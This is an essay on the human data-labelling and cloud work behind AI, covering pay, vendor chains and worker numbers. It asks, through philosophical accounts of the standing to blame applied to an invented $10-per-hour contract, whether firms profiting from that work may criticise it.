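# Complicity in exploitative labour: whether firms that profit from data labelling and cloud work can criticise its harms

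## Data labelling, cloud work and the question of who may criticise them

Data labelling is paid human work that prepares or checks material for artificial intelligence (AI), such as tagging images, rating a chatbot's answers or sorting harmful text. Cloud work is paid work that people do remotely through an online platform. The term comes from Fairwork, a research project that scores platforms on how they treat workers, and is unrelated to cloud computing. The two kinds of work overlap. Someone who tags photographs through Amazon Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, does both. A content moderator with a contract in a Nairobi office does only data labelling, and a translator who finds clients on a freelance site does only cloud work. "Data workers" are people who do labelling or moderation, whether an outsourcing company employs them or a platform pays them by the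 task.

AI developers get most of their data labelling and cloud work through another company. The firm that orders the work and uses the result is the buyer, and the outsourcing company or platform in between is the vendor. Buyers sometimes speak about workers' conditions in audits, supplier standards and public statements, and a listener may well ask what entitles them to do so. A firm that profits from badly paid work may have lost the right to condemn it, its criticism may count for as much as anyone's, or it may owe the workers an admission or a raise before it says anything.

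### The work, and why AI still needs it

GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development ministry, divides the work into stages. Workers first collect and clean text, images, sound and video. They then annotate this data, for example by marking the mood of a sentence, transcribing speech, or drawing boundaries around objects so that a self-driving system can learn to recognise them. Once a model exists, other workers check its output for accuracy and safety. This checking is ongoing because models drift and new situations arise.

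Some data workers handle disturbing material. Before an AI system can write an autopsy report, people have to sort and annotate examples, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi, described zooming in on the wounds of dead people to outline them, in an interview with the news agency AFP reproduced in Casilli's *New Report by AFP* (2025). Content moderators decide whether users' posts may stay on a site. Technology firms then use those decisions to train automatic filters, as *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) notes. One former moderator read up to 700 violent or sexually explicit texts a day, according to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*.

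The newer jobs look quite different. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* that Susana Opazo, a data worker in Chile, films herself doing housework so that developers can train robots on the footage. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes middlemen such as Mercor and Surge, through which lawyers, bankers and programmers write hard questions for chatbots and grade the replies.

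Better models have changed this demand without ending it. A model can learn to code by trial and error without human help, because a program either runs or fails. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such test, so developers now pay professionals to write detailed lists of what a good answer must contain, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. GIZ adds that people are still needed to validate synthetic data, which models generate themselves. That argument relies on studies from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so current hiring is better evidence. On 5 December 2026, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), on the job board AITraining.jobs, listed 4,968 open roles in twelve kinds of work, from transcription to robotics data. Schwartz noted in September, in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026),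 that Google and OpenAI both still use human raters.

### One task, from buyer to worker

In one of the better documented cases, OpenAI hired Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco, whose workers in Kenya read and classified disturbing passages to help make ChatGPT less toxic. The contract was worth $200,000 and paid Sama $12.50 per hour of work, according to Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*, which draws on an investigation by TIME magazine. Sama set the workers' wages, and TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* put their take-home pay at roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early, because the material was harming its staff.

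So the buyer agreed a price and the vendor set wages within it. GIZ holds that lead firms determine compensation as well as contract terms and work standards. That seems too strong for Sama, which decided how to divide a contract rate six to nine times what the workers took home. But buyers do press vendors on price. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's study for the Dutch research group SOMO, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 vendors, while a single client can account for 14 to 48 percent of one vendor's revenue. A vendor that depends so heavily on one client cannot easily refuse a lower price. Google, which had supplied about 30 percent of the vendor Appen's income, ended its contract with Appen in 2024.

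Buyers pass deadlines down the chain in the same way. The buyer sets the volume and the deadline, and the vendor converts them into minutes per item. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* reproduces a Guardian report about a woman who rated Google's AI answers for the outsourcing company GlobalLogic. Her time per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, and each task involved reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words.

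The buyer specifies what counts as a correct label, and the vendor enforces the specification with training, monitoring software and accuracy targets, which GIZ found are often 98 or 99 percent. Vendors also commonly have workers sign non-disclosure agreements. On crowdwork platforms, where a large pool of remote workers takes on tasks as independent contractors, workers are paid for a task only if the buyer approves the result.

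Better-paid experts work under much the same arrangement. In 2026 OpenAI ran a project called Stagecraft through the vendor Handshake AI, with 3,000 to 4,000 freelance specialists paid at least $50 an hour. They invented realistic job assignments in fields from soil science to commercial flying. Handshake reviewed each submission twice, then OpenAI reviewed it a third time and had the final say on quality, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026).

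Workers often cannot tell who is buying their work. A former content marketer, given the pseudonym Katya in the 凤凰网 feature, took a writing job through Mercor, where managers spoke only of "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic's published description of its Claude models confirms that several data work platforms engage and manage the people who work on its projects, but does not name the platforms in that passage. This secrecy makes it hard for an outsider to know whether a firm that criticises low pay also buys low-paid work.

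### How many people do it

Nobody has made a reliable count of data workers. The most widely circulated figure covers online gig workers of every kind, whom Datta and Chen (2023) estimated at 154 million to 435 million in *Working without Borders*, a World Bank study. Image tagging is one example in one of the study's eight categories, which also cover software development, logo design, bookkeeping and translation. The lower figure is an estimate of unique registered workers based on web scraping and website traffic. The upper figure comes from a web survey in 17 countries and includes people for whom gig work is a second or marginal activity; the survey estimate for those who do it as their main work was 132.5 million.

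Several writers have since misapplied the range. Dragstra's *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* (2026) gives it as the number of all platform workers, in an article that also covers food delivery and ride-hailing, which Datta and Chen left out. AI in Arabia's *Worker Exploitation Rife in AI Industry* (2026) uses "between 150 million and 430 million people" in an account of data labellers and content moderators. The confusion is not new. In Hendrix's interview *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (2026), the sociologist recalls that a well-known earlier study from Oxford also counted freelancers, designers and programmers. When a colleague looked at web traffic for data work alone, Venezuela stood out, and the finding gave Posada the subject of a book.

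The larger estimates of the data-labelling workforce look far too high when roughly checked against spending. Oxford Economics (2025), in a study for the vendor Scale AI, put the US market for data annotation at $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion in 2024. Even if world spending were ten times the higher figure, 154 million workers would each receive at most about $325 a year, before any vendor took its share.

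GIZ and AFP both put the number of data workers in the "millions", and the evidence doesn't allow a much more exact estimate. Figures from individual platforms are consistent with this. Amazon advertises more than 500,000 contractors on Mechanical Turk, and Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. Adding such figures up would be misleading, because one person can register on several platforms and many accounts may be idle. Pidoux and colleagues mapped 17 large firms with operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, so the workforce is widely spread, though thin in places. GIZ reports that many data workers hold degrees, and Scale AI reports that 84 percent of those surveyed in the US have at least a bachelor's degree.

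### Four things a firm can do in speech

A buyer that talks about these workers may be doing any of four things, and sometimes all of them in one press release.

A firm that profits from data labelling and cloud work can describe the harms of that work, because whether a description is true doesn't depend on who gives it. Silva reports that Microsoft's human rights assessment of its AI supply chain listed low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions among the risks to data workers.

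A firm can blame someone by holding a particular person or firm answerable for a wrong. It then not only describes the wrong but demands that the target explain itself, apologise or stop. Google and Meta came close to this when, in disputes over workers' claims, they denied being the employer and pointed to their vendors. A firm that says its vendor is the legal employer is only making a claim about who has which legal duties. It blames the vendor if it adds that the vendor did wrong.

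A firm that profits from data labelling can call for rules that would bind its competitors and possibly itself, without naming a culprit. For example, it could urge its government to ratify Convention 193 on decent work in the platform economy, which the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, adopted in June 2026. Dragstra says the convention will protect people who annotate data online, as well as drivers and couriers, once countries ratify it.

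A firm can also blame itself, but that requires admitting fault, and firms are good at stopping just short of that. Appen told SOMO that it had introduced new rates so that all contributors earn at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage, but it admitted nothing about what it had paid before.

The distinctions matter because blaming someone seems to require more than being right. Philosophers call the further requirement standing, the right to blame someone, which a speaker may lack even when the target deserves blame. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share a flat. Ana leaves her dishes in the sink all week, then tells Ben off on Sunday for leaving one pan. Ben should have washed it, but he can fairly reply that Ana is in no position to complain. He would have no such reply if Chloe, who washes up every night, made the same complaint.

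Ana's fault here is hypocrisy, because she blames others for something she excuses in herself without good reason. In a second version of the story, Ana keeps a spotless sink, but she asked Ben to cook for her and hurried him out before he could wash the pan. Her complaint is still awkward, but the problem is now complicity, because she shares in the fault she complains of. In both versions she can still remark that the sink is full, propose a rota, or admit her part. Philosophers disagree about why people lose the standing to blame, and some doubt that such standing exists.

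### An invented case

In an invented case, a developer pays a vendor $10 for an hour of labelling, and the vendor pays the worker $2. The vendor keeps $8 to cover its costs and profit. The developer's price is five times the worker's pay, a lower ratio than at Sama. A living wage there, enough for a decent basic life, would be $3.50 an hour, which is $1.50 more than the worker gets. The vendor could make up the difference by keeping $6.50, or the developer could do it by paying $11.50, provided the vendor passed the extra on.

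The developer then makes one of four statements:

1. It accuses its vendor of underpaying the workers.
2. It accuses a rival developer of using underpaid labour.
3. It says that pay across the industry is too low and asks for a legal minimum.
4. It says that it has itself paid too little and states what it will change.

Statements 1 and 2 both assign blame, but the replies to them differ. The vendor can answer that the developer ordered the work at that price, which is Ben's reply about the hurried dinner. The rival can answer that the developer does the same thing, which is Ben's reply about the full sink. Statement 3 describes an industry and calls for a rule without accusing anyone by name, although the developer belongs to that industry. In statement 4, the developer blames itself and makes a promise. The wording of that promise matters, because a pledge to pay the vendor $11.50 helps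 the worker only if the vendor passes on the extra $1.50.

The worker gets $2 an hour whichever statement the developer chooses. The figures don't show whether the developer knew about the $2, or how much of the vendor's $8 goes on offices, supervisors and software. When making statement 1, a developer that learned of the wage yesterday is in a different position from one that picked this vendor because it was the cheapest.

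## The case that a firm profiting from the work may not condemn it

On one view, a developer that buys badly paid data labelling has no standing to accuse its vendor of underpaying people, even if the accusation is true. If a trade union, a journalist or one of the workers made the same accusation, the vendor would owe them an answer.

In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), G. A. Cohen, one of the first philosophers to examine this question closely, asked who may condemn terrorists. He began with the replies open to a person accused of wrongdoing. She can deny that she did it, or admit it and offer a justification or an excuse. She can also admit that she did it and that it was wrong, but answer that this particular critic is in no position to condemn her. Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, quotes the passages in which Cohen divides this last reply into two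 retorts.

"Look who's talking" is a reply to a critic who has done something similar or worse. In Cohen's example, Shapiro scolds Goldstein for missing an evening at their club, and Goldstein points out that Shapiro missed two the week before. "You're involved in it yourself" is a reply to a critic who helped to bring about the act he complains of. He may have ordered it, asked for it, forced it, left no reasonable alternative, or supplied the means, for example by selling the weapons. Even if a soldier should have refused an order to commit a crime, the officer who gave the order cannot condemn him for obeying, though everyone else still can.

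A vendor that wants to silence the developer buying its services will do better with "You're involved in it yourself" than with "Look who's talking", which requires showing that the developer has done something similar. The developer can reply that it has never paid labellers $2 an hour, or anything else, because vendors hire the workers and set the wages, as Sama did on the ChatGPT contract. The vendor can use a broader description that covers both firms, such as "making money from underpaid people", but the two will then argue about that description.

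The involvement retort needs no such comparison, because the vendor can point to the contract. The developer asked for the work, chose the deadline and the accuracy target, and paid the price that funded the wages. A vendor that gets 48 percent of its revenue from one client, the highest share that Silva found, might add that the client left it no reasonable alternative. Cohen also held that the critic's part in the act need not be wrong in itself, so a vendor can use the retort against a buyer whose contract was legal and whose price was normal for the market.

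The developer can reply that it ordered labelling without asking for low pay. If its price left room for a decent wage, it gave the vendor the means to pay well, and the vendor chose to pay badly. The retort is therefore strongest where the price or the deadline made low pay the only way to fulfil the contract.

Only someone whose act the critic helped to bring about can use the involvement retort. If a developer criticises a rival's contracts, the rival cannot use it, because the critic had no hand in those contracts, but "Look who's talking" is still a good reply.

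Cohen and most of the philosophers who followed him write about individuals, and a company feels no indignation. But Todd notes that Victor Tadros, Antony Duff and Gary Watson have used the same contrast to ask whether a state may hold people responsible for crimes in which it is complicit. If a state can lose standing, a company presumably can too, and its budgets and contracts will usually show what it cares about better than its press releases do.

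### What a critic needs

Todd lists four conditions that philosophers have placed on the standing to blame:

- The blame must not be hypocritical (the non-hypocrisy condition).
- The critic must not be involved in the wrong (the non-involvement condition).
- The critic must have good grounds for thinking the target blameworthy.
- The wrong must be some of the critic's business.

Todd argues that the requirements that a critic have good evidence and that the matter be their business concern something other than standing. Suppose Ian keeps interrupting his partner Ira, and two friends notice. Ian may be within his rights to tell both friends to mind their own business. But one of them, Keegan, interrupts his own partner in the same way, so Ian can also ask him, "Who are you to blame me?" The other friend may still feel indignant in private, but Keegan's indignation would be out of place even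 if he never voiced it, however good his evidence was.

A developer easily meets the requirement that the wrong be its business, since it is paying for the work. It may lack grounds for criticism if it has never asked what the workers earn, but an audit would fix that. The audit wouldn't restore its standing, because a payslip showing $2 an hour would prove both the vendor's fault and the developer's involvement.

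That leaves hypocrisy and involvement. It is unclear why the developer's fault should protect the vendor from complaint, since it does not make the vendor's fault any smaller.

### The hypocrite and equality

Fritz and Miller (2018), in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, use the equality of persons to explain why hypocrites lose that standing. In their example, Jeff and Kate both cheat on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When Jeff reproaches Kate, she calls him a hypocrite. Her reply would lose its force if Jeff blamed himself just as much, so having cheated is not enough to make him a hypocrite. A past failure to blame himself is not enough either. Someone who made a rude remark years ago, has forgotten it, and would now be ashamed if reminded is not a hypocrite when she objects to rudeness.

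Fritz and Miller conclude that hypocrisy lies in how a person is disposed to react. The hypocrite has broken a norm. She is disposed to blame others for breaking it and is not disposed to blame herself, and nothing justifies the difference. They call this a differential blaming disposition, and their argument from it runs as follows:

1. A person who is hypocritical about a norm has a differential blaming disposition about it.
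2. Anyone with that disposition rejects, at least implicitly, the impartiality of morality as regards the norm.
3. Impartiality follows from the equality of persons, so she rejects that equality too.
4. The equality of persons is what gives each person the right to blame others.
5. A person who rejects the ground of a right forfeits the right, unless it is one that nobody can forfeit.
6. So the hypocrite forfeits her right to blame others for breaking that norm.

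Most people would accept the early steps more readily than the claim about forfeiting. Fritz and Miller support that claim with the example of a son who disowns his parents and returns years later to demand his inheritance. His right to the money came from being their son, and he ended that relationship. The comparison is imperfect because a hypocrite, unlike the son, cannot end the relationship in question. She remains other people's equal even if she ignores that equality, and Fritz and Miller agree that the right to blame rests on equality itself, not on her recognising it. They also assume, without much argument, that people can lose the right to blame, unlike the right to respect.

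Even if the argument works, whether it applies to a developer depends partly on how broadly the norm is drawn. The vendor breaks the norm "Pay your employees a living wage", but the developer does not, because the workers are not its employees. The broader norm "Do not keep people on less than they can live on" plausibly covers both. Fritz and Miller draw norms broadly, and count cheating on a spelling quiz and cheating on the LSAT as violations of the same norm.

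The other question is whether something justifies the difference in treatment. A developer will say that it blames the vendor and not itself because the vendor is the legal employer. Fritz and Miller require that the reason actually be good, however sincerely the developer believes it is, so the developer's standing to blame the vendor depends on how far a buyer shares in the wrong.

### Arrogant critics

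Macalester Bell, who rejects the idea of conditions on standing, posed the hardest challenge to explanations of this kind. People can be mean, petty or arrogant when they blame others, and nobody concludes that an arrogant critic has lost the right to complain. Bell saw no reason to treat hypocrisy differently from these other faults. If a developer scolds its vendor in a pompous letter, the vendor may resent the tone, but it still has to explain the wages it pays.

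Fritz and Miller accept that showing hypocrisy is bad isn't enough to show that hypocrites lose the right to blame. They reply that an arrogant person need not exempt herself. She may look down on others for breaking a norm that she keeps, yet be ready to blame herself if she ever broke it. The hypocrite does exempt herself, and so, unlike the arrogant person, she rejects the equality on which her right to blame depends. Bell also pointed out that people can learn from a hypocrite's criticism. Fritz and Miller answer that this shows only that the blame can be useful, and a person can do something useful without having the right to do it.

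The reply separates the hypocrite from the arrogant critic, but it also denies other people the standing to blame. Fritz and Miller describe Olivia, who blames herself and everyone else for lying, except Paige, with whom she is enamoured. They accept that, on their argument, Olivia may not blame anybody for lying, because she too treats people unequally without good reason.

Todd thinks that people who blame selectively still have the right to blame, but are using it unfairly. Todd imagines terrorists who have attacked Paris accusing Westerners of barely noticing a similar attack in Turkey ten months earlier. The accusation may be true, and the unequal concern may be shameful, but this does not protect the attackers from blame.

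Todd seems right about this, and the point matters for firms that buy from several vendors. Suppose a developer denounces one vendor's wages but ignores identical wages at another because it likes the managers there. The denounced vendor can fairly complain about its treatment, but it would be odd if the developer's favouritism also freed that vendor from having to answer the criticism.

### Involvement as evidence of what the critic values

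Todd offers another explanation, that a critic has standing if and only if he is committed to the value that condemns the wrong. Commitment requires at least endorsing the value and having some motivation to act on it. Todd uses this to argue that Cohen's two retorts are the same complaint, supported by different evidence. A critic's past conduct can show that he doesn't care about the value, and so can his involvement in the act.

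The argument depends on a pair of cases. Steffen, a typical commander in a Nazi death camp, hears rumours of an escape. He orders Thomas to check the fence and raise the alarm if he sees anyone. Thomas sees the prisoners and raises the alarm, and they die. Jonas, another commander, secretly opposes the regime and saves whom he can. He gives the same order to keep up appearances, and he picks Thomas because he expects him to take pity on the prisoners and report that he saw nothing. Thomas raises the alarm anyway. Both commanders ordered the act and bear responsibility for it, yet Jonas can surely condemn Thomas, and Steffen cannot. So giving the order cannot be what removes Steffen's standing to condemn Thomas.

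Matt King tries to show that involvement matters in itself. In his example, Charlie takes Linus, who is dieting, to dinner next door to a wonderful ice cream shop, then scolds him for buying a scoop. King thinks that Charlie may have done nothing wrong and still cannot fairly complain. Todd replies that we are bothered because Charlie seems not to care much about the diet.

Todd also thinks that some items on Cohen's list have nothing to do with standing. If the developer really forced the vendor to pay $2, the vendor has an excuse it can offer to anybody, including the workers.

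Cohen's retort can be made against every buyer, but on Todd's account buyers differ. One developer picks a vendor because it is the cheapest and never asks about wages. Another writes a wage of $3.50 into the contract, chooses a vendor with a good record, and discovers that the vendor has falsified its payslips. Both ordered the work and profited from it. The careless buyer resembles Steffen, at least in showing no concern for the people harmed, and the deceived buyer resembles Jonas. It would be strange to tell the deceived buyer that it may not be angry with the vendor.

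Todd's account therefore rules out less criticism than Cohen's, but it is harder to escape where it applies. In the invented case, raising pay to a living wage would add $1.50 to a price of $10, or 15 percent. A developer that knows about the $2 and declines to spend the extra $1.50 gives fairly good evidence of what it values.

Such a developer might still pass Todd's minimum test, which requires only some degree of motivation, by offering ten cents more an hour. Isserow (2022), in *Subjunctive Hypocrisy*, holds that a person truly committed to a value is willing to bear a range of burdens and give up a range of gains for it. This more demanding standard suits companies better, because a company can endorse nearly any value without giving anything up.

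Todd doesn't claim to know why a lack of commitment removes standing. He suggests it may be a basic moral fact with no deeper explanation. That leaves Bell's challenge unanswered, since an opponent can say with equal confidence that arrogance removing standing is also a basic fact.

### Doing better than the target

Todd's later paper, *Let's See You Do Better*, extends the rule to all criticism of people, moral or not. Lucy draws a poor dragon in art class, Dan makes a snide remark about it, and Lucy tells him to do better. Dan's criticism stands if he then draws a splendid dragon, but he has to take it back if his is as bad as hers. Nobody has done anything immoral, so the rule cannot apply only to blame. Todd's norm is that you may criticise someone by a standard only if you do better by that standard. Blame is one kind of criticism, so the non-hypocrisy condition follows.

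This widens the restriction on buyers to cover faults that are not moral failings. A developer whose own labelling guidelines are muddled may not criticise a vendor for writing muddled instructions.

The hardest objection to Todd's view concerns experts. Pavel, a professional, installs a kitchen badly, and his friend Charlie, a teacher, tells him so. Charlie could not do it any better, but his criticism seems fair. Todd answers that Charlie is really criticising Pavel for passing off amateur work as professional, which Charlie does not do. Todd admits he has little argument for this reading except that it saves the norm.

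A developer could redescribe its complaint in the same way. Suppose its vendor advertised fair wages but paid $2. The developer can say that its real complaint is about the false advertising, and it may well be more honest than the vendor. If critics are allowed to redescribe their complaints this freely, the norm will stop few of them.

The norm and the commitment account usually agree about moral matters. Todd argues that this is because doing right, unlike keeping orchids alive, is within a person's control, so anyone fully committed to not lying will not lie. Buying labour is an awkward case, because the worker's wage depends partly on someone else. A developer could raise what it pays a vendor to $11.50 and press for the money to reach the workers, only for the vendor to keep it. The developer would then be committed to a living wage, while the people doing its work still earned $2.

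Snedegar, in *Explaining Loss of Standing to Blame*, sorts rival explanations of why critics lose standing into two types. Fault-based accounts, such as Fritz and Miller's account and Todd's commitment account, trace the loss to a moral fault in the critic. Relative moral status accounts, such as the "be better" norm, require the critic to be better than the target in the relevant respect. Snedegar defends a relative status account and supplies the explanation that earlier versions lacked.

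Snedegar asks what a person refuses when she brushes off blame, and answers that she refuses to express her remorse to the critic. She still has reasons to feel remorse and to apologise to whomever she wronged, no matter who is criticising her. But expressing remorse to the critic on demand would put the critic above her, in something like the position of a person receiving an apology, who can decide whether to let the matter rest. A critic who is no better than she is has not earned that position.

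This explanation fits outsourced labour well. The vendor can refuse to humble itself before the developer, but it still owes the workers an apology and perhaps back pay. So the developer's lack of standing helps the vendor very little, and workers have no reason to fear the principle.

The two types differ on sincere but careless critics. Snedegar adapts an example from Benjamin Rossi in which Frank, who thinks it wrong for parents to gamble with the family's money, gullibly sends $25,000 to someone posing as a deposed prince. Later that day he berates his brother for putting a large sum into a friend's business. Frank is committed to the principle, and when he discovers the fraud he will blame himself as harshly as he blames his brother. Snedegar still thinks the brother may dismiss his criticism.

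The corresponding buyer is a developer that sincerely believes in decent pay but assumed, without checking, that $10 an hour would provide it. On a fault-based account, the developer may be free to condemn the vendor, but on Snedegar's relative-status account it isn't, unless it can show that it has done better than the vendor. Snedegar's account is therefore the most useful for anyone pressing the case against firms, since outsiders can rarely prove that a company is insincere but can often show that it was careless. Snedegar concedes that intuitions about such critics differ and that the argument may end in stalemate.

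Snedegar also sets two limits. First, standing comes in degrees, so a person who has lied once may blame a habitual liar, and a developer that has underpaid workers on one contract could perhaps blame a rival that underpays on all of its contracts. Second, the restriction covers only hostile blame, the kind that carries indignation and demands remorse. People who have done the same thing may usually still offer gentler criticism.

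### Firms that would have done the same

Some AI firms have never bought data labelling. A small company may build its product on another developer's model and then condemn how that developer's data workers live. It is blameless in one sense, but with a bigger budget it might have hired the same vendor at the same price.

Todd thinks this can be enough to remove standing, and gives the example of three shopkeepers who rage at a shoplifter. Simon steals from other shops. Sebastian keeps setting out to steal, but his car breaks down or the shop is closed. Samuel has no car and no suitable shop within walking distance, and regrets that he can't steal. In Todd's view, none of them is entitled to his anger, because only luck separates them.

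Isserow objects that if merely being disposed to do a wrong removed a person's standing to condemn it, almost no one would have standing. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, published in 1963, ordinary people followed instructions to give what they believed were painful electric shocks. Many people who have lived blameless lives would probably have done terrible things in Nazi Germany, or would fail some equally hard test today, and on this view they could not blame the Nazis.

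She therefore holds that a lack of commitment counts only if it has shown itself, though not necessarily in outward conduct. Planning a wrong is enough, and so is indifference to one. In her example, Molly and Naomi hear that an unpopular boy will invite one of them to the school prom, and each resolves to humiliate him. He happens to ask Molly, who does so. Naomi cannot blame her, because Naomi had made the same choice. If Naomi had never thought about the matter and had never looked down on anyone, she could blame Molly, even if she would have been just as cruel in Molly's place.

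Isserow's view is better, since nobody can know what every critic would have done. But it excuses fewer AI firms than it might seem to. A start-up that collected quotes, settled on the cheapest vendor and ran out of money before signing is in Naomi's first position. A company that built on another developer's model for years without caring who had labelled the data is arguably in the same position. The firms that keep their standing are those that have neither bought such work nor shown that they didn't mind it.

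### What the developer may say

In the invented case, where the worker gets $2 of the developer's $10, statement 1 accuses the vendor, statement 2 accuses a rival, and statement 3 calls pay across the industry too low and asks for a legal minimum. The accounts give these answers:

| Account | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | No, because it ordered and paid for the work | No, because it does the same | Yes, as long as it condemns nobody |
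| Fritz and Miller | No, unless it would blame itself as readily | No, unless it would blame itself as readily | Yes |
| Todd, on commitment | Only if its own conduct shows that it cares about fair pay | Only if its own conduct shows that it cares about fair pay | Yes |
| Todd, on being better | Only if it does better than the vendor | Only if it does better than the rival | Yes, if it makes clear that it is not criticising others |
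| Snedegar | No hostile blame, unless it is better than the vendor | No hostile blame, unless it is better than the rival | Yes |
| Isserow | Only if it has never shown a lack of commitment, or has since reformed | Only if it has never shown a lack of commitment, or has since reformed | Yes |

Most of the answers about statement 1 depend on facts the invented case leaves out. The developer's best defence is that its price left the vendor room to pay a living wage. If the vendor's other costs were low and the developer did not know the wage, it can fairly claim to have behaved better than the vendor. If it knew about the $2 wage and renewed the contract, the defence fails, because it had accepted the arrangement it now condemns.

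Statement 2 is harder to defend. The developer can't say that the rival's vendor misled it, and the rival will ask what the developer's own labellers earn. Unless the rival's workers are clearly worse off, or the developer has already fixed its own contracts, every account in the table counts against the developer.

Most of them give no grounds for objecting to Statement 3, since it names no culprit. The "be better" norm is stricter, because a general remark can carry a criticism. Todd borrows a story from the philosopher Neal Tognazzini, who told his partner about Peter Singer's argument that everyone should give at least a tenth of their salary to charity. The partner asked whether Singer gives that much, which he does. People hear "we should all do this" as blame for those who don't, and they want to know whether the speaker does it. A speaker can cancel the implication by admitting that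 he falls short himself and saying that he is not blaming anyone. So a developer that says pay is too low across the industry, including on its own projects, can ask for the legal minimum without claiming to be better than anybody.

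## The case that the criticism counts whoever makes it

Even philosophers who think a vendor may dismiss a buyer's accusation of underpayment accept that the accusation may be true and that the vendor may owe the workers back pay. Their opponents start from this agreement. If it is true that workers earn $2 an hour where a living wage is $3.50, these opponents see little reason to discount the charge just because a firm that profits from the work made it.

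### "You too" and the truth of the charge

The reply "you do it too" (*tu quoque*) is a fallacy when someone offers it as a reason to think a claim false. A smoker who says that smoking causes cancer is still right. Likewise, whether a vendor underpays its workers depends on their wages and on what rent and food cost where they live, whatever contracts the buyer criticising it has signed.

Defenders of standing agree with all of this. Macalester Bell suspected them of attacking the critic to escape the criticism. Tognazzini replies in *On Losing One's Moral Voice* (2015) that Bell has mistaken the purpose of the complaint about standing. Someone who says "look who's talking" is dismissing the critic, and may agree with all of the criticism.

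To explain how, Tognazzini borrows a distinction from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. If a man is standing on your foot, you can point out that it hurts, which draws his attention to a reason he already had to move. You can also demand that he move, which gives him a further reason that exists only because you have the authority to make the demand. Blaming someone aloud also involves a demand, usually for an explanation or an apology. A hypocrite can point out the facts as well as anyone, but her demand gives no further reason. So the vendor is still accountable for the $2 wage, but not to this buyer.

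The rule about standing therefore matters little in the case of data labelling. The wage on the payslip is already reason enough for the vendor to raise it. The buyer's bad record cancels only its moral demand, and the buyer can make other kinds of demand. In Tognazzini's example, an officer can order a friend of lower rank to run laps, however unfit the officer is, because the authority comes from rank. Likewise, a buyer with an audit clause can insist on seeing payslips and refuse to renew a contract that pays below a certain wage.

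A defender of the standing rule can fairly answer that enforcing a contract is not blaming anyone. But then the rule restricts only the demand that the vendor apologise to its client, which is the part of the criticism that workers need least.

### Better than silence, but second-best

Upadhyaya (2023), in *The Good and the Wrong of Hypocritical Blaming*, argues that accurate blame, even from a hypocrite, can make a wrongdoer notice a failing, see how serious it is, apologise and make amends. Silence would achieve none of this. Upadhyaya still thinks the hypocrite acts wrongly, and explains why with a case adapted from the philosopher Shelly Kagan.

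A rescuer enters a burning building and finds a baby and a caged parrot. Carrying both would be hard, so the rescuer leaves with only the parrot. That is better than saving nothing, and the fire was dangerous enough that staying outside may have been permissible. Leaving the baby was still wrong, because the rescuer could have saved it with a little more effort.

The hypocrite fails to have a conversation about both people's faults, which Upadhyaya calls mutual deliberation. In the main example, Amy has publicly shouted a racist insult, and Blake tells her off even though he has shouted a casteist one at somebody else. If Blake is open about his own insult, the two can work out together how to apologise and how to avoid doing it again. Amy is also less likely to get defensive, and Blake is less likely to overdo the rebuke. Admitting the insult isn't enough. If Amy mentions it and Blake says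 "OK" and goes straight back to hers, he is still being hypocritical.

The idea fits a buyer and its vendor even better than it fits Amy and Blake, whose insults were unrelated. In the invented case, the developer's price and the worker's wage are part of the same budget, so a developer that will discuss the wage but not the price has ruled out one of the two possible sources of the missing $1.50.

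An opponent might say that Upadhyaya concedes the main point by accepting that hypocritical blame is wrong. The advice could also backfire. If a developer may keep quiet, but may not accuse its vendor without discussing its own prices, a cautious developer will keep quiet, and the workers may be worse off. Upadhyaya accepts the odd result that doing nothing can be permissible while doing something better than nothing is wrong, and uses the burning building case to argue that this isn't absurd. The exceptions are narrow. A risk of prison might excuse a critic who hides his own fault, but embarrassment rarely would, because he owes his victims an admission anyway.

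Upadhyaya's argument is about what the critic should do, but the decision is easier for those who hear the criticism. A union or labour inspector that receives accurate wage figures from a hypocritical developer should use them, because the workers lose out otherwise.

### Standing as a clue to the wrong

In *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, Yaure (2025) goes further and argues that a critic's standing does not matter in itself, and that people ask about it because it helps them judge whether the blame is accurate and proportionate. Blame is accurate if it identifies a real wrong and the people responsible for it, and proportionate if it demands a response that fits the wrong's severity, its context and the people it affected.

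Yaure's example of complicity is a bank robbery in which the robber panics and shoots a teller. At the hideout the getaway driver calls this despicable, and the robber replies that she is just as involved. Yaure thinks the retort works because the driver seems to be shedding her share of the responsibility, or demanding more contrition than she is owed. If she instead said that they had both made a terrible mess of it, and that she should have gone in herself and left the robber to drive, the retort would seem out of place. She would be no less involved, but she would already have acknowledged her part.

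In the invented case, the vendor's reply that the developer is involved too would direct attention to the price. Whether that price was too low depends on how much of the vendor's $8 goes on costs. Consider two possibilities:

| Vendor's costs per hour | Most it could pay the worker | Is the vendor to blame for the $1.50 gap? |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $5.00 | Yes, it could pay $3.50 and still keep $1.50 |
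| $7.50 | $2.50 | For 50 cents at most; the other $1 has to come from the price |

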